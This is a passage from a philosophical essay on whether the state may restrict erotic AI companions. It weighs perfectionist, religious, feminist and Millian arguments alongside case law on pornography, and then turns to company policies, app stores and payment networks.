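A legal moralist has to show that the adult in case 1 does something wrong, while a perfectionist only has to show that erotic roleplay with a chatbot makes for a worse life. In a review of Robert George's *Making Men Moral* (1993), the philosopher Timothy Mulgan notes that people can think a way of life is less than the best and still deny that anyone who lives it has violated a moral duty. A legislator who thinks a user is only missing out on a better life also has little reason to threaten punishment.

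### George on the moral environment

George, a legal philosopher at Princeton and a Catholic conservative, combines the two views. He thinks that good character is part of living well and that the law may forbid some vices to protect it. He accepts that the law can't make people good directly, because someone who avoids a vice only to stay out of prison has not become more virtuous. His argument is indirect:

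1. People's characters are part of their well-being, as their health is.
2. What other people do and expect makes it easier or harder to have a good character.
3. A common vice therefore damages people's characters, much as dirty air damages their lungs.
4. The state may restrict pollution to protect health, so it may restrict vice to protect character.

In *The Central Tradition*, a chapter adapted from the book, George gives the example of parents who forbid their teenage sons to look at pornographic magazines. If other boys pass the magazines around, the parents will struggle to enforce the rule and their sons will resent it more. The parents have no authority over other people's children, but a legislature does.

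George also thinks legislators may forbid only the few practices that are incompatible with any morally good life, because there are many basic goods and many good ways to build a life around them. Even then, they should weigh the practical drawbacks of enforcement. The state can't usefully compel things like gratitude, which lose their value when people offer them under threat. The law professor Sherif Girgis, in The Dispatch's *Civil Liberties Don’t Impede the Common Good—They Advance It*, gives friendship as another example. He adds that a ban on pornography in the home might need enforcement powers that officials could too easily abuse.

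The comparison with pollution doesn't fit case 1 very well. Smoke drifts into other people's lungs, and the boys in George's example see the magazines because their friends show them, but nobody else sees what the user in case 1 types. Companions could still change what people expect of each other if companies advertise them everywhere and users talk about them at work, so the argument supports limits on advertising more than it supports a rule about private conversations. George could answer that companions damage the user's character, which then affects everyone else. That is a claim about how companions change people, and the trials so far have found little sign of it.

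The libertarian writer Bill Glod, in *Legal Moralism in Tension with Justice*, points out another difference, that people can usually decline a vice but can't choose not to breathe. He also thinks George is inconsistent about self-respect. George says that a ban on pornography doesn't damage the self-respect of people who oppose it, because they will simply think the law is mistaken. Glod asks why the convictions of people who disapprove of pornography can't be just as firm when it is legal. George has a fair reply, which is that temptation works on people who already agree they should resist it.

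George treats monogamous marriage between a man and a woman as the only good setting for sex. Glod's main objection, which is harder to answer, is that George expects readers to grasp this directly. A reader who doesn't grasp it has no reason to accept that case 1 involves a vice.

### Raz, Wall and the means the state may use

Joseph Raz, who taught legal philosophy at Oxford, was a perfectionist and a liberal. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he held that politics should help people pursue good ways of life and "discourage evil or empty ones". But he thought a good life in a modern society has to be autonomous, meaning people shape it through their own choices. For this they need a range of worthwhile options and freedom from coercion and manipulation.

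Raz thought autonomy was valuable only when people use it to pursue something good, so nobody loses much if a worthless option disappears. He still opposed criminal laws against harmless conduct, because prison takes away nearly all of a person's options, good and bad, and the threat of prison subjects a person's will to somebody else's. According to George's summary in *The Unorthodox Liberalism of Joseph Raz*, Raz held that the law should discourage victimless immorality by non-coercive means rather than criminalise it.

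This protects companion users less than it first seems to. Raz's argument is powerful against imprisoning the user in case 1, but a ban on sale threatens only the company with punishment. If erotic companions are worthless, users lose little of value when the company withdraws them, but if they are merely second best, a ban removes something that some people could reasonably choose. So we can't use Raz's theory to decide on a sales ban without first judging how good or bad companions are.

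Steven Wall, a former doctoral student of Raz, shares his view in *The legacy of Joseph Raz* that a liberal state should not be neutral about how people live, but he is more willing to let the criminal law protect people's characters. Elsewhere he suggests a restricted kind of neutrality. If people in a society follow several ideals of the good life that can't be rationally ranked, a state that promotes the good should support them evenly. For example, it shouldn't favour marriage over life in a monastery if both are equally good. Under this rule, a state could still discourage a life spent with an AI companion, but only after showing by reason that it ranks lower.

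Thomas Hurka (2021) explains in *Perfectionism* that whether perfectionists favour liberty depends largely on which things they count as good. If self-direction is one of them, perfectionists have a reason to leave people alone even when those people choose badly.

### Does talking to a chatbot frustrate the purpose of conversation?

Some religious critics think that AI companions are bad in themselves, whatever their effects on marriage or society. Marc Barnes argues in *AI Chatbots Are Evil*, written for the Catholic magazine New Polity, that human acts have natural purposes. Eating is for nourishment, so people who make themselves vomit after meals frustrate its purpose. Conversation is for communion with another mind, and a chatbot has no mind, so anyone who converses with one frustrates that purpose too. Barnes doesn't think it helps to remember that the chatbot is a program, because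 conversing with something already means treating it as intelligent. He therefore objects even to discussing Sophocles with an AI girlfriend.

In New Polity's *Why Chatbots Are Female*, Barnes adds that chatbots tempt men to lust even without explicit content, because they are mysterious, helpful and endlessly available. He says "we should destroy" the technology but proposes no law. Both essays mainly urge readers to abstain.

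New Polity's *In Defense of AI Chatbots* replies to Barnes from within the same tradition. It agrees that treating a machine as a girlfriend is immoral, but argues that Barnes has shown only that *some* uses of chatbots are wrong. For example, designers give satellite navigation a human voice to make it easier to use, and no driver takes it for a person. The essay compares chatbots to alcohol, which some people should avoid and others use well, and says Barnes's argument supports prudence rather than prohibition.

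The reply may concede too much about the girlfriend. People talk to dogs, to newborn babies and to a husband's grave, and this doesn't seem to frustrate any purpose. An act can fail to achieve a purpose without working against it. Chewing gum doesn't nourish anyone, but it doesn't work against nourishment as bulimia does. Barnes could answer that a grave doesn't talk back, whereas a companion imitates the response the speaker hopes for. That objection would be good if the imitation deceived the user or replaced conversations with people, but it has much less force against a woman who flirts with a companion for an hour and then rings her sister.

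The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *What Should We Do About Chatbots?* makes a secular argument that doesn't depend on natural purposes. It grants that a chatbot may leave someone less anxious, but objects that people take one desire, such as the wish for relief, out of a larger human relationship and then use a machine that only gratifies that desire. This describes some companion use very well. But restaurants similarly take eating out of the family meal, and that is a problem only for people who eat all their meals there.

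### Pope Leo XIV on faces and voices

On 15 May 2026, Pope Leo XIV signed *Magnifica humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter on church teaching) about safeguarding the human person in the time of AI. The date was the 135th anniversary of *Rerum novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on workers and capital, according to the Vatican's official notice, *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026).

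The pope had already warned about chatbots in January, in *Preserving Human Voices and Faces* (Leo XIV, 2026), his message for the church's World Day of Social Communications. He writes that chatbots simulate a relationship by imitating human feelings, and that because they are always available and excessively "affectionate", they can become "hidden architects of our emotional states". He worries most that people will lose contact with those who differ from them. Friends have wishes of their own, and we have to learn to live with those wishes. Someone who replaces friends with a system built around their own thoughts lives in "a world of mirrors" and loses the chance to meet anybody else.

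In the message, Pope Leo calls for appropriate regulation to protect people "from forming emotional attachments to chatbots", though he doesn't say what the rules should be. This aim is surprisingly broad because he seems to want to prevent attachment itself, whereas rules against manipulation leave users free to become attached to a companion that treats them honestly. Taken literally, it would cover a widower who knows exactly what his companion is and is fond of it anyway. Leo also asks companies to be open about how they design their models, so that users can give informed consent, and asks schools to teach people to treat AI as a tool. He says the task is to guide innovation, not stop it.

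### Marriage, births and habits

American social conservatives worry more about what companions will do to families. In the Institute for Family Studies article on AI lovers, Grant Bailey and Michael Toscano argue that love between humans builds the future because it leads people to have and raise children. In their survey, people open to an AI partner were three times as likely to be completely dissatisfied with life, though this may only mean that unhappy people are more willing to try one. Bailey and Toscano want Americans to resist politically, and they cite the Supreme Court's approval of age checks for pornography sites as a sign that resistance can succeed. They don't name a law that would keep companions from adults.

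In *Lusting after illusions*, published in WORLD, Nathanael Blake of the Ethics and Public Policy Center comes closer to calling for a ban. He expects many men who use erotic chatbots to become unfit for relationships with real women, because the chatbots never refuse, never leave and adapt to every wish. He thinks people with these habits will also make poor parents, employees and citizens. He complains that Americans respond half-heartedly for fear of looking like prudes or luddites, and says a ban would require them to stop believing that happiness means maximising pleasure.

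In Christianity Today's *Synthetic Love Will Tear Us Apart* (2025), the former pastor Chris Poblete asks only for personal restraint. He is responding to OpenAI's promise to "treat adult users like adults" by allowing erotica. He argues that adulthood means giving oneself to others, and that doing whatever one likes after an age check is "adolescence with a credit card". He believes that people come to resemble what they love and practise, so a little easy intimacy each day will gradually make them selfish. His remedy is worship and the company of real people.

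The argument about births is not really perfectionist, because a government may want more children simply to pay for pensions. It is also speculative, and neither side has good evidence. American birth rates had been falling since 2007, long before today's companions existed, and CNA (2025), a Catholic news agency, reports that Elon Musk thinks romantic companions could ease demographic decline. If the state could discourage whatever keeps adults from having children, it could also discourage monasteries. George himself says that marriage is not morally obligatory for everyone.

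Claims about habits are more plausible. Someone who spends years with a partner who never disagrees may well become impatient with people who do. But Blake treats this as obvious, when it needs to be tested in longer studies. It is also as much a reason to redesign companions as to ban them, since a company can build a character that disagrees, gets bored and suggests calling a friend.

### Should the state be neutral?

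Many liberals think the state should not rank ways of life, even if its ranking is correct. Wall's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, sets out several versions of this principle. One allows the state to promote a view of the good life only with the consent of the people it governs. Another requires a consensus in society. A third forbids the state to justify its actions by appealing to any view of the good about which reasonable people disagree. This third version is close to John Rawls's idea of public reason, which requires reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept.

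A tax on erotic companions would fail the third test if its only justification was that sex belongs in marriage. A rule requiring companions to let users say goodbye would pass, because people of any religion or none dislike manipulation.

Neutralists usually appeal to respect for persons. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues that people's doctrines are so much a part of their search for meaning that a government that denigrates those doctrines treats the people who hold them as less than equal. Perfectionists reply that people can change their minds. On their view, a state that explains why it favours friendship over chatbots appeals to citizens' ability to weigh reasons, and citizens can respect that. Nussbaum's argument is most convincing for religion. Most users don't build their lives around an AI companion, but a man who considers his companion his wife might feel the insult much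 as a believer would.

Perfectionists also deny that social peace requires neutrality, and Raz warned that neutrality would endanger valuable parts of a culture that depend on public support. Most states already depart from neutrality when they fund museums and orchestras. *Liberal Neutrality and Moderate Perfectionism* (2013) defends a middle position, in which the state relies on "qualified judgments" about the good life. In the case of AI companions, the modest judgment that nearly everyone needs some human company would be much easier to defend than the claim that sex with a chatbot is always degrading.

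### People with few alternatives

An AI companion may improve the life of someone who has little else. The philosopher Neil McArthur made a similar case for sex robots in *Robot Sex* (2017), which he edited with Danaher. He argued that sexual pleasure is good for people and that opportunities for it are very unequal. Some people can't find a partner because of disability, isolation or a shortage of potential partners where they live, and a robot could give them some of what others have. He also thought robots could help couples who want different amounts of sex.

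McArthur's argument applies to erotic chatbots, which are far cheaper than robots, though they offer no touch. McArthur also answers perfectionists on their own terms by claiming that some lives go better with artificial sex in them. A critic can reply that being wanted by somebody is what matters in sex, and that a machine can't supply that. This is a reason to think that a companion is worse than a lover, but not that it is worse than having neither.

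Some religious critics accept part of this. *AI Companions*, from the Institute for Human Ecology at the Catholic University of America, acknowledges that people who are socially anxious, neurodivergent or adjusting to a new place often report feeling less lonely in the short term. A few months of conversation with a companion might help a widow through the worst of her grief, or it might help her avoid facing it. Friends who know her could probably tell which, but lawmakers can't write that judgment into a statute.

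### The same argument against gay people

The record of such arguments is a good reason for caution. Devlin called homosexuality a miserable way of life. In the 1990s the legal philosopher John Finnis, whose work George builds on, argued that sex between two men or two women can't truly unite them and gives them only the illusion of sharing a common good. George, Girgis and Ryan Anderson later wrote a book against same-sex marriage. Blake and Poblete now similarly describe AI romance as an illusion of love.

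Perfectionists can answer that one bad application doesn't refute a theory. They can also say that the cases differ greatly, because a gay man's husband loves him back, looks after him when he is ill and needs looking after in return. Many people came to support same-sex marriage because they saw that gay couples loved and cared for each other, which is a perfectionist reason. That reason doesn't support a relationship with an AI companion, in which, as far as anyone knows, only one party has feelings.

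This answer explains the difference convincingly, but it doesn't show that legislators can reliably tell when a relationship is empty. Those who punished gay men were also sure they could, and they rarely listened to the people in the relationship. Legislators who want to discourage AI romance should therefore find out what users get from it before concluding that it does nothing for them. They should also prefer measures that would do little damage if their judgement is wrong.

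### A weekly roleplay and a lonely evening

Perfectionism gives little reason to object to case 1 as it stands, because the case describes a single activity and not a whole life. The user might be a married woman who spends half an hour a week on a fantasy that her husband finds funny, or a man who has given up on other people altogether. Only the man's life looks worse, because it lacks other people. George would probably condemn both, since he counts pornography as a vice, but that judgment depends on his view of sex.

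The perfectionist has most to add in Case 5. Suppose the user is cheerful, well informed, free to leave, and scores in the normal range on every well-being questionnaire. A soft paternalist then has no reason to intervene. A perfectionist can still say that something is missing, because nobody knows this person well or depends on them. Many people would agree, and would be sad to see a brother or a daughter live that way.

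It doesn't follow that the state should take the companion away. George's point about gratitude applies here, because the law can't create a friendship by closing an app. Whether the user would be better off depends on what would replace those hours. A healthy man of 25 might join a football team, but a housebound woman of 85 might go back to the television. On Raz's view, the state has a duty to provide worthwhile options, which it doesn't fulfil by removing a poor one.

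### Taxes, warnings and human company

Raz mentioned taxes, grants and honours as ways for a state to favour good activities without threatening anyone with prison. These measures still involve some compulsion, because the state forces people to pay taxes. Wall (2017), in *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, allows that such "noncoercive" perfectionism may be indirectly coercive. But a higher price interferes with a person's life much less than a criminal record does.

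A tax would target case 5 poorly. Suppose a companion costs $20 a month and the state adds a 50% tax. Someone who uses it for three hours a day would pay about 33 cents an hour instead of 22. Someone who uses it for two hours a month would pay $15 an hour instead of $10, and would be much more likely to cancel. A tax that rose with hours of use would affect the heavy user more, but most of the revenue would come from the lonely people it is supposed to help.

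Warnings place almost no burden on users. Futurium's *Two Magnificences A Secular Response to Magnifica Humanitas*, posted on a European Commission platform, proposes regular reminders that the interaction is simulated, along with time limits. Such a reminder is neutral because it only states a fact. A message that human friends are better for you is a value judgment, and a lonely person might find it insulting. Time limits are more intrusive than either, unless users set their own.

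The strongest case is for spending public money on human company. A city could pay for visitors to housebound people, transport for disabled people who want to go out, or a café where a newcomer can sit with others without spending much. This would give the user in case 5 a better option without removing the one they have. Many neutralists could support it, because people with very different views of the good life agree that unwanted loneliness is bad. Britain has had a minister for loneliness since 2018 without much complaint that the government was imposing a way of life. The main drawback is cost, because a human visitor can't talk to thousands of people at once as an AI companion can.

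## Equality between women and men as a ground

Some feminists would object to simulating rape with a chatbot even if no user ever assaulted anyone and every user lived well, because the practice might help keep women in a lower position than men. They can make this objection without saying what makes sex or a life good.

### MacKinnon and Langton on subordination

The American legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon developed this argument about pornography in the 1980s, alongside the writer Andrea Dworkin. MacKinnon argued that men treat women according to how they see them, and that pornography teaches men to see women as enjoying submission. She thought this made inequality especially hard to change, because people experience it as desire. She also claimed that pornography not only causes women's subordination but is itself subordination, just as a "whites only" sign is itself a piece of segregation.

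The philosopher Rae Langton defended this claim in *Speech Acts and Unspeakable Acts* (1993), drawing on J. L. Austin's point that people do things by speaking. When a legislator in apartheid South Africa declared that black people could not vote, the declaration ranked them as inferior and took a power away from them. Langton argued that pornography can rank women in a similar way and can also silence them. If a man has learned that a woman's "no" is part of a sexual game, she can say the word and still fail to refuse, because he doesn't hear it as a refusal.

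The legislator's words had this effect only because he had authority, and critics doubt that pornographers have any. Langton replied that they have it if their viewers treat them as experts on sex. A private roleplay seems to have less authority than a film, since the user helped write it and knows it is fiction. But a man who also asks his companion for dating advice may take its view of women seriously.

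### The Indianapolis ordinance

MacKinnon and Dworkin campaigned for local laws based on this theory, and Indianapolis adopted one in 1984. It defined pornography as "the graphic sexually explicit subordination of women, whether in pictures or in words", if the work also presented women in one of six ways, for example as enjoying rape. The city treated pornography as sex discrimination. Any woman could file a complaint against people who made or sold it, and anyone attacked as a direct result of a particular work could seek damages from its maker or seller.

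In case 2, the chatbot's text would have met the definition if the character came to enjoy the rape, and a woman could then have filed a complaint against the company. Much of the material in case 1 would not have made the company liable, because sellers had a complete defence if their material only showed women as submissive or on display.

A federal appeals court struck the ordinance down the next year. Easterbrook (1985), in *American Booksellers Association, Inc. v. Hudnut*, accepted the city's premises, including that "depictions of subordination tend to perpetuate subordination" and that subordination leads to lower pay, battery and rape. He said in a footnote that the studies conflicted and that he was deferring to the legislature on a disputed question of fact. But he held that if pornography works by changing how people think, this only shows its power as speech. Racist propaganda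 and television also shape attitudes, and the First Amendment protects them.

In his view, the city was wrong to choose between viewpoints. Its law allowed an explicit scene between equals but not an equally explicit scene of a woman enjoying submission. He called this "thought control". The Supreme Court affirmed the decision in 1986 without writing an opinion, according to Media Coalition. Feminists had argued on both sides, and some opposed the law in the *Brief Amici Curiae of Feminist Anti-Censorship Taskforce, et al., in American Booksellers*.

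Under *Hudnut*, an American legislature could hardly ban an AI companion from writing scenes in which a woman enjoys being raped while allowing scenes in which she has her attacker arrested. But the ruling does not show that MacKinnon was wrong about what pornography does.

### Butler and Labaye

Canada's Supreme Court took the opposite view in *R v Butler*. Donald Butler, who owned a shop in Winnipeg that sold and rented hard-core videos, faced 250 charges under a law against the "undue exploitation of sex". *Obscenity*, a research paper for the Canadian Parliament (Robertson, 1992), explains that the judges reinterpreted the law's main purpose as preventing harm to society, especially the harm that degrading material does to attitudes towards women, rather than expressing moral disapproval. *LEAF and Pornography* (Busby, 2014) describes how a feminist legal organisation, the Women's Legal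 Education and Action Fund, argued that this harm was linked to equality between women and men.

Justice John Sopinka divided pornography into three kinds. Explicit sex with violence would almost always be obscene. Explicit sex that was degrading but not violent would be obscene if it created a substantial risk of harm. Other explicit sex would generally be lawful unless the producers had used children. By these standards, a company selling the roleplay in case 2 would be at risk, but one selling the roleplay in case 1 probably would not. Users would be safe in both cases because the court held that the law did not cover private viewing.

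The new rationale did not protect everyone equally. Human Rights Watch's *A Ruling Inspired by US Anti-Pornography Activists is Used to Restrict Lesbian* (1994) reports that officials used *Butler* to prosecute a lesbian magazine and destroy books meant for gay readers. The judges had kept an older test based on what the community would tolerate other people seeing, and a community that dislikes gay sex may easily find it degrading.

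The court abandoned that test in *R v Labaye* (2005), a case about a Montreal club where members had group sex. Xtra's *Supreme Court rules in favour of sex clubs* reports that Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin asked who "the community" was in a country whose people hold such different views. By seven votes to two, the judges ruled that prosecutors must prove that the conduct causes or seriously risks a harm that threatens a value in Canada's constitution or similar basic laws, and that the harm is serious enough to be incompatible with the proper functioning of society.

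Equality is one of those values, so the argument from equality survived *Labaye*, but it became much harder to prove. The majority said that bad attitudes are not crimes and that courts can't assume sexual images lead to antisocial behaviour. In practice, judges may have changed less than the test did. Jochelson and Gacek (2019) found in *Reconstitutions of Harm* that courts still fill gaps in the evidence with intangible harms that reflect "judicial tastes".

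### Reasons that every citizen could accept

In an Oxford thesis, Rivers tries to build an argument from equality that doesn't depend on a link to sexual assault or a contested view of sex. The thesis concerns humanoid sex robots, which don't yet exist in the form it describes. Its main example is a robot that learns from experience and usually consents. One day the robot says no, and its user carries on anyway.

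The usual liberal reasons for a ban don't seem to apply, since researchers disagree about the harm, the user violates no human being's rights, and courts protect much private sexual conduct. Laws against cruelty to animals are a poor model, because animals suffer and these robots would not.

Critics of sex robots have therefore turned to ideals of how people should live. The theologian Noreen Herzfeld considers using one a form of idolatry, and a follower of John Finnis could object that it sets people against the good of marriage. Kathleen Richardson, who founded the Campaign Against Sex Robots in 2015, appeals to a "politics of love" in which sex must be mutual. Danaher appeals to good character. Rivers thinks none of these arguments can justify a law, even if one of them is true, because they don't meet the standard of public reason.

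John Rawls developed that standard in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He thought free people will always disagree about religion and morality, and that many of those who disagree will be reasonable. He therefore argued that on fundamental political questions, citizens should give each other reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. A public reason has to concern society's main institutions, make sense without any particular religion or moral philosophy, and draw on ideas already part of democratic political life.

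Rivers borrows an example from the philosopher Amy Baehr. A campaigner could argue for restricting violent pornography because nobody should objectify the human body, or because the pornography undermines women's status as equal citizens. The first reason depends on a particular view of sex and the body, while people with very different views can accept the second. So public reason doesn't exclude feminist arguments in general. Lori Watson had already recast MacKinnon's argument in Rawls's terms in 2007.

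### Disbelief of women who report rape

Rivers's own argument has six premises:

1. Justice applies in private life too, so the state may take an interest in what people do at home if it undermines the equal standing of others.
2. Equal citizens need effective means of using their basic rights. A right not to be raped is worth little if the police and courts don't take reports of rape seriously.
3. Rape myths, such as the belief that a real victim would behave in a certain way afterwards, make people less likely to believe women who report rape.
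4. Pornography that depicts sexual violence spreads these myths.
5. Simulated rape with robots would spread them even more effectively.
6. The state may discourage attitudes that stop citizens from treating each other as equals, as it does when it acts against racial discrimination.

Rivers concludes that the law may prohibit simulated sexual violence with robots.

The claims about justice need argument more than data. Some feminists read Rawls as leaving the home outside politics, but Rivers points out that he later denied that any private sphere is exempt from justice. Rivers also argues that concern about disbelief is already part of public life, citing British guidance that prosecutors should challenge rape myths in court and a 1979 United Nations convention that commits 189 countries to eliminating prejudice against women.

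The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it *testimonial injustice* when prejudice leads people to give someone's word too little weight. Researchers could test whether rape myths have this effect by giving the same testimony to people who do and don't believe the myths. Rivers cites research in which people who accepted the myths were more likely to dismiss allegations. According to official British figures in the thesis, only 16% of women who had been raped or sexually assaulted by penetration since the age of 16 had told the police. Some of the others may have kept silent out of fear or a wish to forget, rather than because of myths.

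The evidence that pornography spreads the myths is weaker. Rivers relies on reports from people who work with offenders and survivors, and on studies that associate violent pornography with worse attitudes to women. But men who already distrust women may be more likely to seek it out. The same selection problem leaves the research on assault unsettled, yet Rivers treats the research on attitudes with much less caution. A better study would ask people to judge the same rape reports before and after a year of using pornography, and compare them with similar people who did not use it.

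Even a real effect might barely change what happens in court. If 10% of adults believe a rape myth, the chance that a random jury of twelve includes at least one believer is about 72%. Suppose that 1% of adults simulate rape with a machine and that this converts a tenth of them to the myth. The share of believers then rises to 10.1%, and the chance that a jury includes one rises by only about 0.4 percentage points. The effect would be larger if users passed the myth on to their friends, or if many more people simulated rape this way.

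The government can also tackle disbelief directly. It can train police officers, and judges can warn juries about rape myths, as English judges already do. In *Butler*, Sopinka answered a similar suggestion by saying that education and legislation complement each other. His answer is fair when both work, but training restricts nobody's private life, so it should come first when the evidence for a ban is this weak.

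### From robots to chatbots

Rivers says that the argument also supports prohibiting AI-generated pornography that depicts sexual violence. Since Rivers holds that words can be pornography, the prohibition seems to cover the text in case 2. Rivers would also give robots a legal right against simulated rape. The right would protect women's equality rather than the robots' feelings, much as a company's property rights serve human beings. Rivers doesn't extend this right to pornography, which doesn't stand in for a human partner in the same way.

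The main reason to expect robots to be worse than films is that they would learn from records of human sex, with all the prejudice in them, and users couldn't inspect what they had learned. Language models also learn from what people have written, including a lot of erotica. But Rivers assumes "narrow" AI, which does only a few things, and suggests that a system with more humanlike intelligence would not spread bias in the same way. Today's language models fall somewhere in between. The model that writes a rape scene can also explain, if asked, why a rape myth is false. Without waiting for the robots, researchers could collect and code scenes to find out how often companions repeat such myths.

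The content of the scene also matters. A story in which the victim says no and secretly means yes could well teach someone to doubt women who report rape. If the victim in case 2 plainly doesn't want sex and suffers for it, the scene is horrible, but it doesn't suggest that she consented. A companion in case 1 that treats every hesitation as flirting might spread the myth more effectively. Rivers's argument therefore supports a rule against particular messages better than a rule against simulated violence. In the United States, a rule against particular messages would conflict with *Hudnut*.

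Text also raises a difficulty within Rawls's theory, because he gave special priority to basic liberties, including freedom of speech. Sex with a robot is mostly conduct, whereas writing a scene with a chatbot is using words. A Rawlsian should therefore want stronger evidence before restricting chatbots than before restricting robots.

### Women and gay men who use companions

These theories are mostly about men using female machines. *Desire in Code* (2025) describes sex robots as products mainly for heterosexual men, but the popular characters on Character.AI are mostly male, and in violent scenarios there the user is more often the victim. A woman who imagines a man overpowering her is not practising contempt for women. She might still absorb the idea that "no" means yes, which could matter if she served on a jury. Rivers's argument therefore covers her use in principle, but a law that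 restricted women's fantasies to make women more equal would be hard to defend to those women.

The Indianapolis ordinance also applied to scenes in which men took the place of women. But it is much less clear how a scene of domination between two men keeps women subordinate. Rivers's concern about disbelief applies better to such scenes, because male victims also face rape myths, and only 19% of them had told the police. However, the Canadian experience suggests that officials given the power to ban degrading sex may use it first against gay people.

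### Should men be ashamed of AI girlfriends?

The argument from equality can also apply to case 1. *Should Men Be Ashamed of Their AI Girlfriends?*, an April 2026 post by the doctoral student Isaac Shur on the American Philosophical Association's blog, argues that even respectful roleplay with an AI girlfriend is implicitly misogynistic. She is an object that the man controls, with no needs of her own and almost no ability to refuse. Shur thinks that choosing her over the difficulties of a real relationship signals a wish for women to be like that. Shur also thinks that lonely men deserve sympathy more than shame.

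Shur judges women with AI boyfriends less harshly because many of them say they are retreating from men who treated them badly. This is reasonable, but if motives matter, they should matter for each person, and men's motives vary too. A shy man may use a companion because he is afraid of bothering women, and a woman may simply like having a boyfriend who obeys her.

The inference from enjoying a compliant character to wanting compliant women is also doubtful, since people who like detective stories don't usually want more murders. It is more plausible for a man who complains that his wife isn't more like his chatbot. Shur is writing about shame and proposes no law, but Mill worried about public opinion as well as legal punishment. A friend may tell a man who makes that complaint that his attitude is ugly. Shaming every man who has an AI girlfriend would mostly hurt the lonely ones whom Shur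 wants to spare.

### Is this a harm argument?

Rivers says that simulated violence can produce testimonial injustice without necessarily harming anyone. But a woman whom the police wrongly disbelieve out of prejudice is harmed in Feinberg's sense, because they wrong her and set back her interest in seeing her attacker convicted. If simulated rape makes such disbelief more common, it contributes to harm to others, even though nobody can trace a particular officer's doubts to a particular user.

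Rivers has therefore identified a harm that differs from the one most people argue about and that researchers have studied much less in connection with machines. The harm is still remote, since it depends on what police officers and jurors later decide. Calling it a failure of reciprocity, Rawls's name for fair terms between equal citizens, explains why people of any outlook should care about it, but doesn't reduce the evidence that a ban would need. Rivers partly accepts this. In the thesis, Rivers considers the objection that smoking sets a bad example and so could also undermine people's freedoms, and replies that smoking would be a political vice too if those effects were proven. By that standard, crime dramas and romantic novels could also be political vices.

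Langton makes a different claim, that pornography itself ranks women as inferior, which would make it wrong even if it caused no later harm. But ranking people takes authority and usually an audience, and a man typing alone to a program has little authority and no audience. The company that writes the character and offers it to millions of people has much more of both.

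## Company policies and the seller's responsibility

Companies decide most of what adults can do with an AI companion. If a company trains its model to decline erotica, the user in case 1 has to go elsewhere, even if the law allows it. Mill wanted his principle to limit social pressure as well as legal punishment, so a company that refuses an adult something harmless might seem to violate that principle.

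A company that won't write erotica usually isn't violating Mill's harm principle, because Mill also left people free to keep away from habits they disliked. The company is in much the same position as a painter who turns down a commission for a nude, since the customer can still own one. It doesn't have to show that erotica harms anyone. Its owners may dislike erotica or want to sell to schools, and moral disapproval may be a good reason not to make a product even if it is a bad reason for a law.

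Besides declining requests, companies can close accounts. OpenAI warns in its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, that people who break its rules may lose access to its systems, though they can appeal. Someone who loses a ChatGPT account may lose a companion, years of conversation and a tool they need for work. Mill remarked that for anyone without independent means, being shut out of employment can be as effective as prison. Losing one account is far less serious than that, but being excluded by every large AI company would be a serious penalty. A company should therefore have a better reason for closing an account than for declining a request.

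### App stores and card networks

An adult loses little when one app refuses a scene, because there are hundreds of companion apps on the market and people can run models at home. But most of those apps reach phones through Apple's or Google's store, and most take payment through Visa or Mastercard. Apple's guidelines exclude "overtly sexual or pornographic material", and Google Play has a similar rule. A developer can avoid the stores by running a website, but a business that can't take cards will struggle to stay in business.

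In 2025, the Australian campaign group Collective Shout asked payment companies to stop serving sites that sold games like *No Mercy*. Steam then withdrew a number of sexual games, and itch.io, a smaller shop, hid its adult titles from search. Both cited demands from payment companies. Mastercard said it had not required restrictions on any game and allowed all lawful purchases. The players who lost access could hardly tell who had made the decision, let alone appeal it.

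The painter's defence works badly for a card network, because its staff neither write nor read the scene, so processing the payment hardly involves their consciences. A network is more like an electricity company, and most people would not want one to cut off customers because it disliked what they read. Since users have so few alternatives, there is a good case that app stores and card networks should refuse business only when it is illegal or harms others, which is close to Mill's standard.

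Card companies sometimes have such a reason. In 2021, Mastercard began requiring adult sites to document the age and consent of people in their videos, after reports that Pornhub was hosting recordings of abuse. The next year, a federal judge in California let a woman sue Visa over payments to the site, which had hosted a sexual video of her as a child. These concerns apply to realistic images in case 4, but not to a text conversation with an invented adult, where nobody has been filmed.

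When an official pressures a company into a restriction, the restriction is the state's, and Mill's principle applies directly. In 2015 Thomas Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wrote to Visa and Mastercard urging them to stop serving Backpage, a site that carried advertisements for sex. Both did so within days. In *Backpage v. Dart*, the Seventh Circuit held that Dart had probably violated the First Amendment by threatening the card companies into doing what he could not lawfully do himself. A legislator who failed to ban erotic companions might likewise press card companies to stop serving the businesses that sell them.

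### Mill on the gambling house

Mill found sellers a harder case than users. In chapter V of *On Liberty*, he accepted that society must tolerate gambling and sex outside marriage. He then asked whether a person should be free to keep a gambling house or be a pimp, and said the question lay "on the exact boundary line between two principles".

In the seller's favour, he argued that making a living from a permissible act can't turn it into a crime. Society may try to dissuade people from private conduct but may not force them to stop, and others should be equally free to encourage it.

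He argued against the seller that the state may not punish private conduct for being bad, but may treat whether it is bad as an open question. People should then decide for themselves, as free as possible from the influence of someone who profits from one answer. They seem to lose nothing when that influence is removed, because gamblers could still play at home or in a club they paid for themselves.

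Mill thought the argument against the seller had considerable force, but he would not say whether it justified punishing the keeper of a gambling house while the gambler went free. He was more definite that sellers' profit from excess didn't justify banning alcohol, since people can use almost anything to excess and moderate drinkers need somebody to sell it to them. He still called the dealers' interest in drunkenness a real evil, which he thought entitled the state to impose restrictions and demand guarantees that would otherwise infringe liberty.

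Companies that make AI companions are more like wine merchants than pimps, because most of their customers use the product moderately and some benefit from it. On Mill's reasoning, the state may not ban the sale of companions just because a few people overuse them, but it may regulate how companies profit from overuse.

How a company profits from its users depends on how it charges them. Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month and each hour of conversation costs the company five cents. Someone who talks for 90 hours a month brings in $15.50 after costs, and someone who talks for 10 hours brings in $19.50. The light user is more profitable each month, but if the heavy user stays for three years and the light user cancels after three months, the company makes $558 from the heavy user and $58.50 from the light one. A company that sells subscriptions therefore has little interest in long conversations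 themselves, but a strong interest in customers who can't bring themselves to leave. A company that sells advertising or charges by the message also profits from the hours people spend talking.

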